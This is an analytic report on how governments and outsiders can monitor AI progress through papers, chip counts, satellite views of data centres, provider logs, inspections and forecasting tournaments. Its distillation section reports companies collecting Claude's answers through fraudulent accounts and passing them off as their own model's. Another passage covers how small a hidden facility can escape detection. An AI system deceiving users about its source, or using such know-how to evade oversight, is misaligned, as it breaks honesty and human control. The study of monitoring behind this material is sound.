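Even a perfect growth forecast would predict only the number of papers on a subject. Researchers write more about a subject for many reasons, including new funding or a public emergency. One of the 71 emerging topics that Small and colleagues picked was swine flu, which grew because of an outbreak. Software releases, government actions and other outside events played a part in more than half of the topics.

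The forecasts that Klavans and colleagues made for AI in 2018 show the difference. Their top ten topics included generative adversarial networks (a way of producing realistic images), convolutional neural networks, image captioning and hate speech detection. These were sensible choices, but convolutional networks already had more than 4,200 papers, so hardly anyone in the field needed the warning. The closest topic to today's language models was word embedding, an older way of representing words as numbers. In 2020, within the forecast period, OpenAI published GPT-3, which could do many language tasks from a few examples. This ability came mostly from scaling up a known design, and a count of papers on that design could not have shown what the larger model could do.

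A capability can also improve without more papers being published about it, as OpenAI's pretraining did in 2026. And most new ideas never lead to a product. *Will This Idea Spread Beyond Academia?* followed more than 450,000 scientific concepts that first appeared between 1995 and 2014 and found that only a small proportion reached inventions or drug trials.

One way around the problem is to forecast the outcome that matters, using growth as one of several predictors. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* does this for new medical treatments, combining a cluster's recent growth with features such as the share of its papers that clinical studies cite. For AI, an analyst could use growth in papers to predict a benchmark score. The prediction would be useful only if it were more accurate than extending the benchmark's past trend.

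### Adding experts

In CSET's *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) state that data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions, and recommend using data to prepare a discussion among experts. They tried this with six people who knew both AI and the US Department of Defense. They started with the 34,387 clusters in CSET's map that contained papers from the department or its affiliates, selected 17 on AI whose papers other clusters often cited, and sent these to the experts a week before a workshop.

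The experts were surprised by a fast-growing cluster on detecting forged images, which most of them had known little about. They also noticed that eight clusters concerned robots and navigation and could together matter for military drones, a connection that could not be seen from any cluster's growth rate. They noticed too that large language models were missing, although the study was published two years after ChatGPT came out. Probasco and Schoeberl blamed this absence on the delay between discoveries and papers and on their own selection rules.

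The missing language models are the best argument for including experts, because the data could not show that anything was missing. But the experts with the largest networks of contacts, built up for this purpose, found the data less useful. The workshop showed that data can improve a conversation among experts, but it did not test whether their judgements about the future improved as a result.

Forecasting tournaments can test that, because their questions concern events that either happen or don't. IARPA's *ForeST* programme combined the literature indicators from FUSE with the judgement of many experts. Software would suggest questions based on patterns in papers and patents, and people would then estimate the chances of specific milestones. ForeST's public tournament, SciCast, covered hundreds of events in science and technology using a prediction market, in which participants bet on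 outcomes and the prices serve as probabilities. Related questions were linked, so a bet on one could change the odds of the others.

Dividing the work this way is better than asking either software or experts to do all of it. Software can scan tens of thousands of clusters for unusual activity, while an expert can judge whether a technique is likely to work on a larger model. A probability for a dated event is also more useful than a yes or no about growth, because a government can weigh it against the cost of preparing. The weakness is that a market will give no warning of a development that nobody thinks to ask about and that has left no trace in the literature.

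### How long the traces take

DeepSeek's mHC technique shows how slowly these systems respond to an advance. The first three rows of the table are events, and the rest are estimates based on the delays and rules described above.

| Date | Trace or step |
|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | DeepSeek posts the mHC preprint. A database that adds arXiv papers every week could have a record in early January. |
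| January 2026 | Developers find "MODEL1" in DeepSeek's public code, a clue to a new architecture but not to mHC itself. |
| April 24, 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4. Its settings file confirms the use of mHC, and its technical report builds on the preprint. |
| End of May 2026 | The preprint appears in a database with the 150-day delay that Rahkovsky and colleagues assumed. |
| 2027 | ETO can make its first growth forecasts with a full year of papers published after the preprint. |
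| Spring 2028 | The topic emerges, if it takes the average 2.3 years that Small and colleagues found. |
| September 2028 | The preprint is 1,000 days old, so CSET can use it to help define a cluster. |

The preprint gave outsiders almost four months' notice of a technique in V4, but only if they read it and guessed that DeepSeek would use it. A record that appeared 150 days after the preprint would have come five weeks after the model. Other researchers can cite a preprint within days, but a few early citations are weak evidence that a method will last, especially when the paper comes from a famous company.

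Frontier labs work much faster than this. DeepSeek took about 16 months to go from V3 to V4, and Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026. A company that kept Anthropic's pace would have trained about 25 more models by the time the mHC preprint is 1,000 days old.

Until the preprint is old enough to help define a cluster, ETO's software assigns it to an existing one, so a burst of papers on mHC would look like growth in an older topic. CSET redraws the clusters only about every two years and last did so in 2025. If it keeps to that schedule, the preprint will still be too recent in 2027 and will first help define a cluster in 2029, three years after V4.

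## What do costlier sources add?

Some costlier sources give earlier evidence than papers do, because they record the money, chips, buildings and people that research needs. But subscriptions to Scopus and Web of Science mainly offer tidier records of papers. Many of these sources have no public price, so the table lists them in rough order of cost.

| Source | What it observes | Who can obtain it | Main error |
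|---|---|---|---|
| Company and talent data | Investment, hiring, moves between employers | Subscribers | Missing deals and outdated profiles |
| Chip-sales accounting | How many chips each company owns | Analysts with time to piece together sales records | The owner may not be the user |
| Satellite and thermal imagery | Buildings, cooling and power equipment | Anyone who pays an imagery vendor | Equipment does not show what the chips are doing |
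| Logs held by AI companies | Requests sent to a model, and the accounts behind them | The provider | Outsiders cannot check who sent the requests |
| Human sources and intercepted communications | Plans, methods and results | Mostly governments | Sources can be mistaken or dishonest |
| Agreed inspections | Chips and the work they do | Parties to an agreement | Inspectors see only the sites they know about |

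Company data is the cheapest of these sources, and free tools such as ETO's Country Activity Tracker include some of it. Talent databases compile online CVs and job advertisements, so they can show that a researcher has joined a company that publishes no research. They rarely show what the researcher does there, and a burst of hiring may mean only that the company has raised money.

### Counting chips

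Advanced AI chips are easier to track than most products because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Epoch AI has used this to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming a company. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That would limit the size of any secret cluster, but the limit would still be very high.

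Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are or who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, so a count by owner can attribute much of an AI developer's capacity to the companies it rents from. To locate the chips, analysts have to look for the buildings that house them.

Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres accounted for only 15% of the 20.2 million chips when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the first is a share of chips and the second is a share of computing capacity. The second also has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, because the world total is an estimate.

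### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from news reports, company announcements or its own earlier research. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. To count equipment, Epoch AI buys more detailed images from vendors such as Airbus, or pays for a satellite to take new ones. It looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

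The cooling equipment is the most informative, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a cooling unit can remove given its type and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates the power available to the computers:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

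The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. An image of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water circulation capacity stated in a permit document works out at about 212 MW.

Air quality permits are also useful because they list a data centre's backup diesel generators and their capacity. A data centre normally needs one because these generators pollute the air. Companies sometimes disclose a site's power supply or number of chips. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

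Few sites are as easy to check as Omaha. Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other figures available, but Epoch AI had used those figures to adjust the model, so it may do worse on new sites. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model can't estimate power for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

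Estimating computing capacity from power requires another assumption, about which chips the site uses. Epoch AI usually infers this from the owner's purchases and the date the building opened. It gives the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the entry for the whole site, estimated 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026. For late 2028 it projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents. Power would rise by two-thirds and computing capacity by a factor of 4.5, so most of the projected growth in capacity comes from the assumption that Google will install better chips. Epoch AI calculates the entry's $9 billion cost estimate by multiplying the power by $38 billion per gigawatt, so it is not separate evidence either.

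The entry names Google DeepMind as the user of the site but marks this as speculative. Even when the user is known, an image can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Thermal images from drones, which Epoch AI sometimes uses, can show that a site has started operating, but not what it is running.

Epoch AI (2025) released the results for free, including the satellite images it had commissioned, so anyone can count the fans and challenge the estimate. Users may republish the data if they credit Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to model data centres, but it sells the model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

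Free and paid sources don't always agree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. They may be using different measures. Readers without a SemiAnalysis subscription can examine only how Epoch AI reached its ranking.

### How small a facility can outsiders find?

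Large data centres are easy to detect, but not all AI research needs one. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection gets harder as facilities shrink. The first three columns of the table summarise their findings for sites that nobody is trying to hide. The last two are calculated from the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3, assuming that the facility uses its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s.

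| Size, in H100-equivalents | By satellite, without permission | By electricity records, with the utility's help | Time to repeat V3's pre-training | Time to train a model with 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (about 10 MW) | Mostly detectable | Visible as a large, steady load, but so are some factories | 11 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 (about 1 MW) | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | One of thousands of similar loads | 16 weeks | 9 years |
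| 100 (about 0.1 MW) | No distinctive feature | One of millions of similar customers | 3 years | 90 years |

A 10 MW facility stands out because it needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. About 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin, because Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single analysis, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A better classifier, or an intelligence agency, might find data centres below 10 MW.

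Aircraft and drones can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but they need access to the airspace and can photograph only the outside of a building. Electricity records can reveal a large load but not what it is for. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites.

Satellites are therefore well suited to finding sites that could train the largest models. A facility would need roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents to reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations within a year. But a facility a tenth of that size could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in under four months, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below the threshold. Someone who watched only the largest sites could miss important research.

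Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents whose owners want to keep them secret, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Permits, sales records and tips from staff can help outsiders find sites of any size, but smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

### What a provider's logs show

A company that sells access to its model can see users' requests, which may include unpublished research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states the company considers adversaries. Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders normally learn only what the provider chooses to publish from such logs.

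Anthropic's most disputed findings concern distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, however, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report accused seven companies and gave totals for five.

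| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
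| MiniMax | 13 million | No total | – |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No total | – |

According to the February report, Anthropic linked accounts to companies by comparing network addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. Some other AI companies had also seen the same users on their own services. Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced other requests to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

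If the accusations are right, the logs recorded research that the other sources in this section probably would not have revealed so early. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its launch. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for its own AI research, including work on model architecture.

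The September report also accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as output from its own model, Kimi. It accuses DeepSeek of something similar. Anyone who tested these models through the companies' own services at the time may have been testing Claude without knowing it. A tester who downloaded the weights would have avoided this problem.

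Logs can still be wrong, particularly about who sent a request. Chinese companies reach Claude through resellers that serve many customers, and Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Its figures for Alibaba have also changed a lot. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure of 151 million covers May to July. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, and even at that rate the extra 122 million would have taken about 41 days. Usage may have surged, but after June Anthropic probably also attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

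Anthropic's records also end when Claude's answer leaves its servers, so they can show that a company collected answers, but not how much those answers improved its models. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but a count of exchanges cannot prove this.

### Replies and doubts

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to make Kimi K3. US officials said K3's sources included Anthropic's Fable 5. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable was released publicly on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusation political, said it lacked evidence and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a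 model's output.

Xian's reply makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but it does not address Anthropic's claim that Moonshot had been collecting answers from earlier Claude models since before February. The copyright objection is about whether distillation is theft, not whether it took place.

On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically extracted knowledge from American models, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Their statement would strongly support the allegations if the agencies had evidence of their own, but less so if they relied on the American developers' logs. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique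 that American developers use too, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, had dismissed the June accusations against Alibaba as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Both sides have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has used its findings to argue for US controls on chip exports, and by September SenseTime was also among the accused.

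Outsiders can look for signs of distillation in finished models, but the results are hard to interpret. Users reported that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, but a model could also pick up that name from conversations posted online. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that telling Kimi to be Claude did not change its style or behaviour, and suggested that any Claude material in its training had blended into its usual personality. An independent auditor with access to Anthropic's logs could check the number of exchanges and the evidence linking them to each company. The auditor would also need the Chinese companies' training records to measure how the exchanges affected Kimi or Qwen.

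### Spies, whistleblowers and inspectors

Governments can also recruit informants inside a laboratory, break into its computers or intercept its communications. In principle, these methods can reveal a new algorithm before any paper or product does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes them among six ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement. A government can use them without the other country's consent, but the review rates their effectiveness as unclear, and other countries would find the evidence hard to verify.

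Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff are simpler, and other kinds of agreement have used them. They work best when many people know about a violation. A small, loyal team is less likely to report one, and interviewers may not notice when someone lies.

Inspectors can learn more if a country lets them in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. The main drawback is political, since a government must open some of its most valuable facilities to a rival. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

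Chips made before an agreement would still be a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could monitor known chips and track new ones even under a very strict limit, but would struggle to find small undeclared clusters. One proposal they reviewed would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The smallest facilities that satellites can reliably find are about 600 times larger than that.

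The other three methods in Baker and colleagues' review are technical. Chips could keep secure records of their own work, devices could read the data passing between chips, or sensors could measure the chips' power use to check whether it fits the declared work. Much of this equipment does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. It would also have to keep models, data and code confidential, or few governments would accept it. An inspection that worked perfectly could therefore confirm that a training run stayed within a limit without revealing what the researchers discovered.

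### Can rivals watch each other's progress?

Some proposals for avoiding an AI war depend on governments knowing how advanced their rivals' AI is. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country seemed close to dominating others with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, its rivals would sabotage the project. Fear of sabotage would discourage countries from trying.

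Jason Ross Arnold objected in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments cannot observe AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. They can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much. China might stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or American spies might miss a powerful new architecture and react too late. Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised US officials although it needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. R1's base model, V3, supports his point because it cost less than Llama 3 70B but was more capable.

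Arnold adds that progress may come too suddenly, and in too many laboratories, for spies to keep up. Spying can also make matters worse. A government that breaks into a rival's laboratory to see how advanced it is can also steal the research while there, and the rival cannot tell which was the purpose. Each side would then have reason to increase secrecy or spread false information, making the other's estimates less accurate. Accusations based on hidden evidence can also raise tensions. The distillation dispute is a mild example, in which China threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on such accusations.

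Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' AI projects and prepare ways to disrupt them. MAIM would add warnings, gradual escalation and talks about which activities are unacceptable, and could lead to agreed inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the most dangerous stage, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, to last months or years before it produces superintelligence. That would give rivals time to notice and respond.

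This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that governments could tell when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja do not directly answer Arnold's point that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress in algorithms. Their own warning sign, fully automated AI research, makes his objection harder to dismiss, because a data centre looks much the same from above whether people or AI systems are designing the experiments inside it. To tell the difference, a government would need company records, informants or inspectors with far more access than most current proposals would give them. METR had that kind of access at Anthropic and still needed 11 weeks.

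## When open and costly sources could be compared, which was right?

Whether governments can monitor each other's AI progress depends partly on how well they have done so far. A fair comparison of open and costlier sources requires dated estimates from both on the same question, and a correct answer that later becomes known. Few cases meet all these conditions, and the closest ones don't involve AI.

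### Why failures are easier to count

An intelligence agency with an informant in a foreign laboratory has good reason to keep the informant secret. Its failures are harder to hide, because the public can see when a president is surprised, and an inquiry often follows. If an agency gets 80 of 100 warnings right, but the public hears about five of the successes and 15 of the failures, the agency will seem to be right a quarter of the time.

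Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that many scholars and officials think critics of US intelligence generalise from a handful of cases. They add that nobody could check this, because the agencies did not systematically score their own estimates. Governments do occasionally publicise a success. SCSP's *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition* cites the US warnings of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which the government declassified quickly to counter Russian disinformation.

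Open sources have a selection problem too. A think tank will announce a secret base it finds but may never mention a months-long search that found nothing. SCSP also points out that private companies can choose the contracts and opportunities that show their strengths.

The best way around both problems is to let someone read reports from both kinds of source. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee did this for COVID-19, reviewing classified reports from December 2019 and January 2020. According to Fortune (2023), they found that the most useful early warnings came from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts, and saw little sign that the most sophisticated secret collection had helped policymakers. The article counts all three as open sources, which favors open sources in the comparison, because the public can't read diplomatic cables.

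IARPA planned a more systematic test in its Mercury programme. According to AFCEA's *Decoding the Future for National Security*, the programme would compare forecasts from intercepted communications with forecasts from open data, then try combining them. The events to be forecast included military mobilisations, terrorist attacks and disease outbreaks, but not advances in AI.

### Who missed DeepSeek?

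DeepSeek's R1 is the most famous AI surprise so far, but the company had been publishing the ingredients for a year.

| Date | What became public | Connection to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Papers on DeepSeek's first language model and on splitting a model into many small experts | V3, the base of R1, uses a version of this expert design |
| February 2024 | A paper on mathematical reasoning, with a cheaper method of training by reward | DeepSeek trained R1 with this method |
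| May 2024 | V2, a large open-weight model that was cheap to run | V3 kept its main design |
| November 20, 2024 | A preview of a reasoning model, which people could try online | An early version of the same line of work |
| December 26, 2024 | V3, with its weights, a technical report and the $5.576 million cost figure | DeepSeek trained R1 from V3 |
| January 20, 2025 | R1, with its weights and a paper | – |
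| January 27, 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall by nearly 17% | – |

Investors had a lot of money at stake, but they did not react until a month after DeepSeek published the cost figure that alarmed many of them, and two months after the preview went online. The failure, whatever its cause, was not limited to intelligence agencies.

The claim that the agencies gave no adequate warning appears in an opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. It infers this because senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, but concedes that much of what the agencies knew is classified. It also cites reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the fall of 2024.

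Officials' professed surprise is weak evidence that an agency missed DeepSeek, because they could be just as surprised if the agency had written an accurate report that nobody read. Officials may also have political reasons to describe an event as someone else's failure. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) reported that eight days after Trump took office, his press secretary said the Biden administration had "sat on its hands" while China developed the technology. But Axios noted that Biden had restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

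Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, its staff told members of the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that the company was probably four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese. OpenAI had access to its own unreleased research, which no outsider could match, and it predicted the timing correctly but did not foresee which competitor would catch up. DeepSeek's papers would have helped identify that competitor.

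*Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (Fist, 2025) told Congress that DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips was known. It blamed the surprise on a shortage of technical expertise in government. Washington's first reaction therefore depended on DeepSeek's own account of its models. Fist thought the models were about eight months behind the best American ones, so an early independent test might have reassured people as well as warned them.

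The clues are easier to pick out afterwards. The Cipher Brief's list includes flattering profiles in the Chinese press in 2023, a large office, and computing subsidies in DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou. The same clues would also have pointed to companies that never built anything remarkable. The papers and models were better evidence, because anyone with the right skills could examine or test them. Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek* later used OpenAlex to profile the 222 researchers named on five of the company's papers, 31 of whom had worked on all five. An analyst could have started the same work on the earlier papers in 2024, with only the usual trouble over Chinese names.

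On the public evidence, failing to pay attention to information was a bigger problem than failing to collect it. The DeepSeek case can't show that open sources beat secret ones, because there is no dated estimate from either that anyone can score. SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek's abilities before R1, and the agencies may have done so too.

### GLM-5.2 and a different kind of surprise

By June 2026 Washington was paying attention. Silicon Valley was impressed when Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, appeared to match models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks independently, but people were already arguing about how far behind China was. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* says the main disagreement was now about how quickly China was catching up, rather than whether it was.

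Published estimates of the American lead over China varied widely. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites assessments that open Chinese models were three to six months behind, while Stanford HAI's figures suggested that the gap in quality had almost closed. One model release could not settle which estimate was right, because they did not all measure the same thing. A model can match its rivals on programming tasks and still be months behind on others, or its developer may lack the chips to serve many customers.

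The government was also better prepared to test models itself. CAISI had evaluated DeepSeek's V4 within about a week of its release that April, which is roughly what Fist had asked for. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios he thought China might well have much better models that it had kept private, and testing released models can't settle that. More attention to public traces would have helped with R1, but only access to company secrets could show whether Stamos is right.

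### Good forecasts that few people used

Getting attention is a problem even for forecasts made inside the intelligence agencies. In 2010 the agencies started a prediction market on their classified network, where employees bet points on world events. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. The Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers had no access to classified information, won a public forecasting competition that IARPA ran from 2010 to 2015.

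IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared the two on 139 questions that ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. They used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is:

Score = (probability given − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The classified market scored 0.23 and Good Judgment's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower when calculated from the unrounded scores.

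Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, objected to many people's conclusion that this showed amateurs had beaten spies, because the two sides had combined their forecasts differently. The classified market set a price through trading, which works poorly when few people trade. Good Judgment asked people for probabilities, gave more weight to those with better records and other promising traits, and then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

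The last step, called extremising, makes sense because each forecaster usually knows something the others don't. If many people independently arrive at 70%, their combined evidence should justify more confidence than any of them has alone. One way to extremise is to square the odds. A 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3, which become 49 to 9, or about 84%.

Good Judgment had tried other methods on its volunteers' forecasts too, and technicalities and colleagues compare the results.

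| Forecasters | How they combined forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with classified access | Prediction market | 0.23 |
| Good Judgment volunteers | Best weighted and extremised method | 0.15 |
| Good Judgment volunteers | Prediction market | About the same as the classified market |
| Good Judgment volunteers | Simple average | Notably worse than the classified market |

Volunteers could therefore look better than the agencies, equal to them or worse, depending on how the forecasts were combined. When both sides used a market, access to classified information made little visible difference. The researchers also chose the winning method after seeing the results, although they reported that several others were within 2% of it. The obvious next test would be to apply Good Judgment's method to the agency employees' forecasts.

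Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, accept part of the criticism. They say that, contrary to a common claim, the study did not compare the agencies with "superforecasters", the project's most accurate volunteers. The winning method also drew on ordinary volunteers. The popular claim that top amateurs did 30% better than analysts with secret data goes back to a newspaper column of November 1, 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the study's 139 questions had closed. The columnist may have seen earlier results, but can't have been describing the study's final ones.

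The classified market did better than ordinary intelligence reports, but that comparison has problems too. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted them as questions on the market. The reports expressed likelihoods in words, so experienced analysts had to convert them into percentages. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019), objected that the market may have attracted better forecasters because people chose whether to join, and that they could update their forecasts, while reports written to a deadline often can't be updated.

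The conversion into percentages may have mattered even more, since technicalities and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between how accurate the analysts' own forecasts were and how accurate the reports seemed when the same analysts interpreted them. There were only about five analysts, but this suggests that the study partly measured their forecasting skill.

Few people used the market's forecasts. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the forecasting projects. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. Funding ran out in 2020. When asked what it would take to make such projects permanent, 60% of the interviewees mentioned bureaucratic obstacles, 56% mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities,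 and 48% mentioned ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Officials who ignored good forecasts on their own network for ten years could also have missed a Chinese company's papers on arXiv.

### Counting American warheads

The best match between an outside estimate and a secret government figure comes from nuclear weapons. On May 3, 2010, the Obama administration published *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, which put the stockpile at 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists and his colleague Robert Norris had been estimating this number for years without access to classified information.

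Published accounts differ on how close they came. Kristensen, in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, wrote at the time that they had been 87 warheads off in February 2009, which implies an estimate of about 5,200. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, says they were about to publish an estimate of 5,100, only 13 off, when the official figure came out. The older estimate is the fairer test because they committed to it before anyone could check it. It was less than 2% too high, even though the stockpile was shrinking in the meantime.

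Norris and Kristensen (2010), in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010*, used simple multiplication to estimate the number of warheads on submarines. The United States had 14 submarines that carried nuclear missiles, two of which were usually under repair. The other 12 carried 24 missiles each, or 288 in all. At an estimated average of four warheads per missile, that gives 1,152 warheads. Norris and Kristensen then added about 500 warheads on land-based missiles, 316 for bombers and 500 shorter-range weapons, for a total of 2,468 ready for use.

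But that is less than half of the stockpile. The rest was in storage, where counting launchers doesn't help, so the analysts needed clues from the government. In 2004 officials announced that they would cut the 2001 stockpile "nearly in half" by 2012. In December 2007 they said they had already done so, and would cut another 15% by 2012. Anyone with a good estimate for 2001 could therefore work out the approximate total. The analysts also found clues in budgets. The government planned to upgrade 63% of one type of warhead. Norris and Kristensen put that share at roughly 2,000 weapons, which implies a total of about 3,200 of that type.

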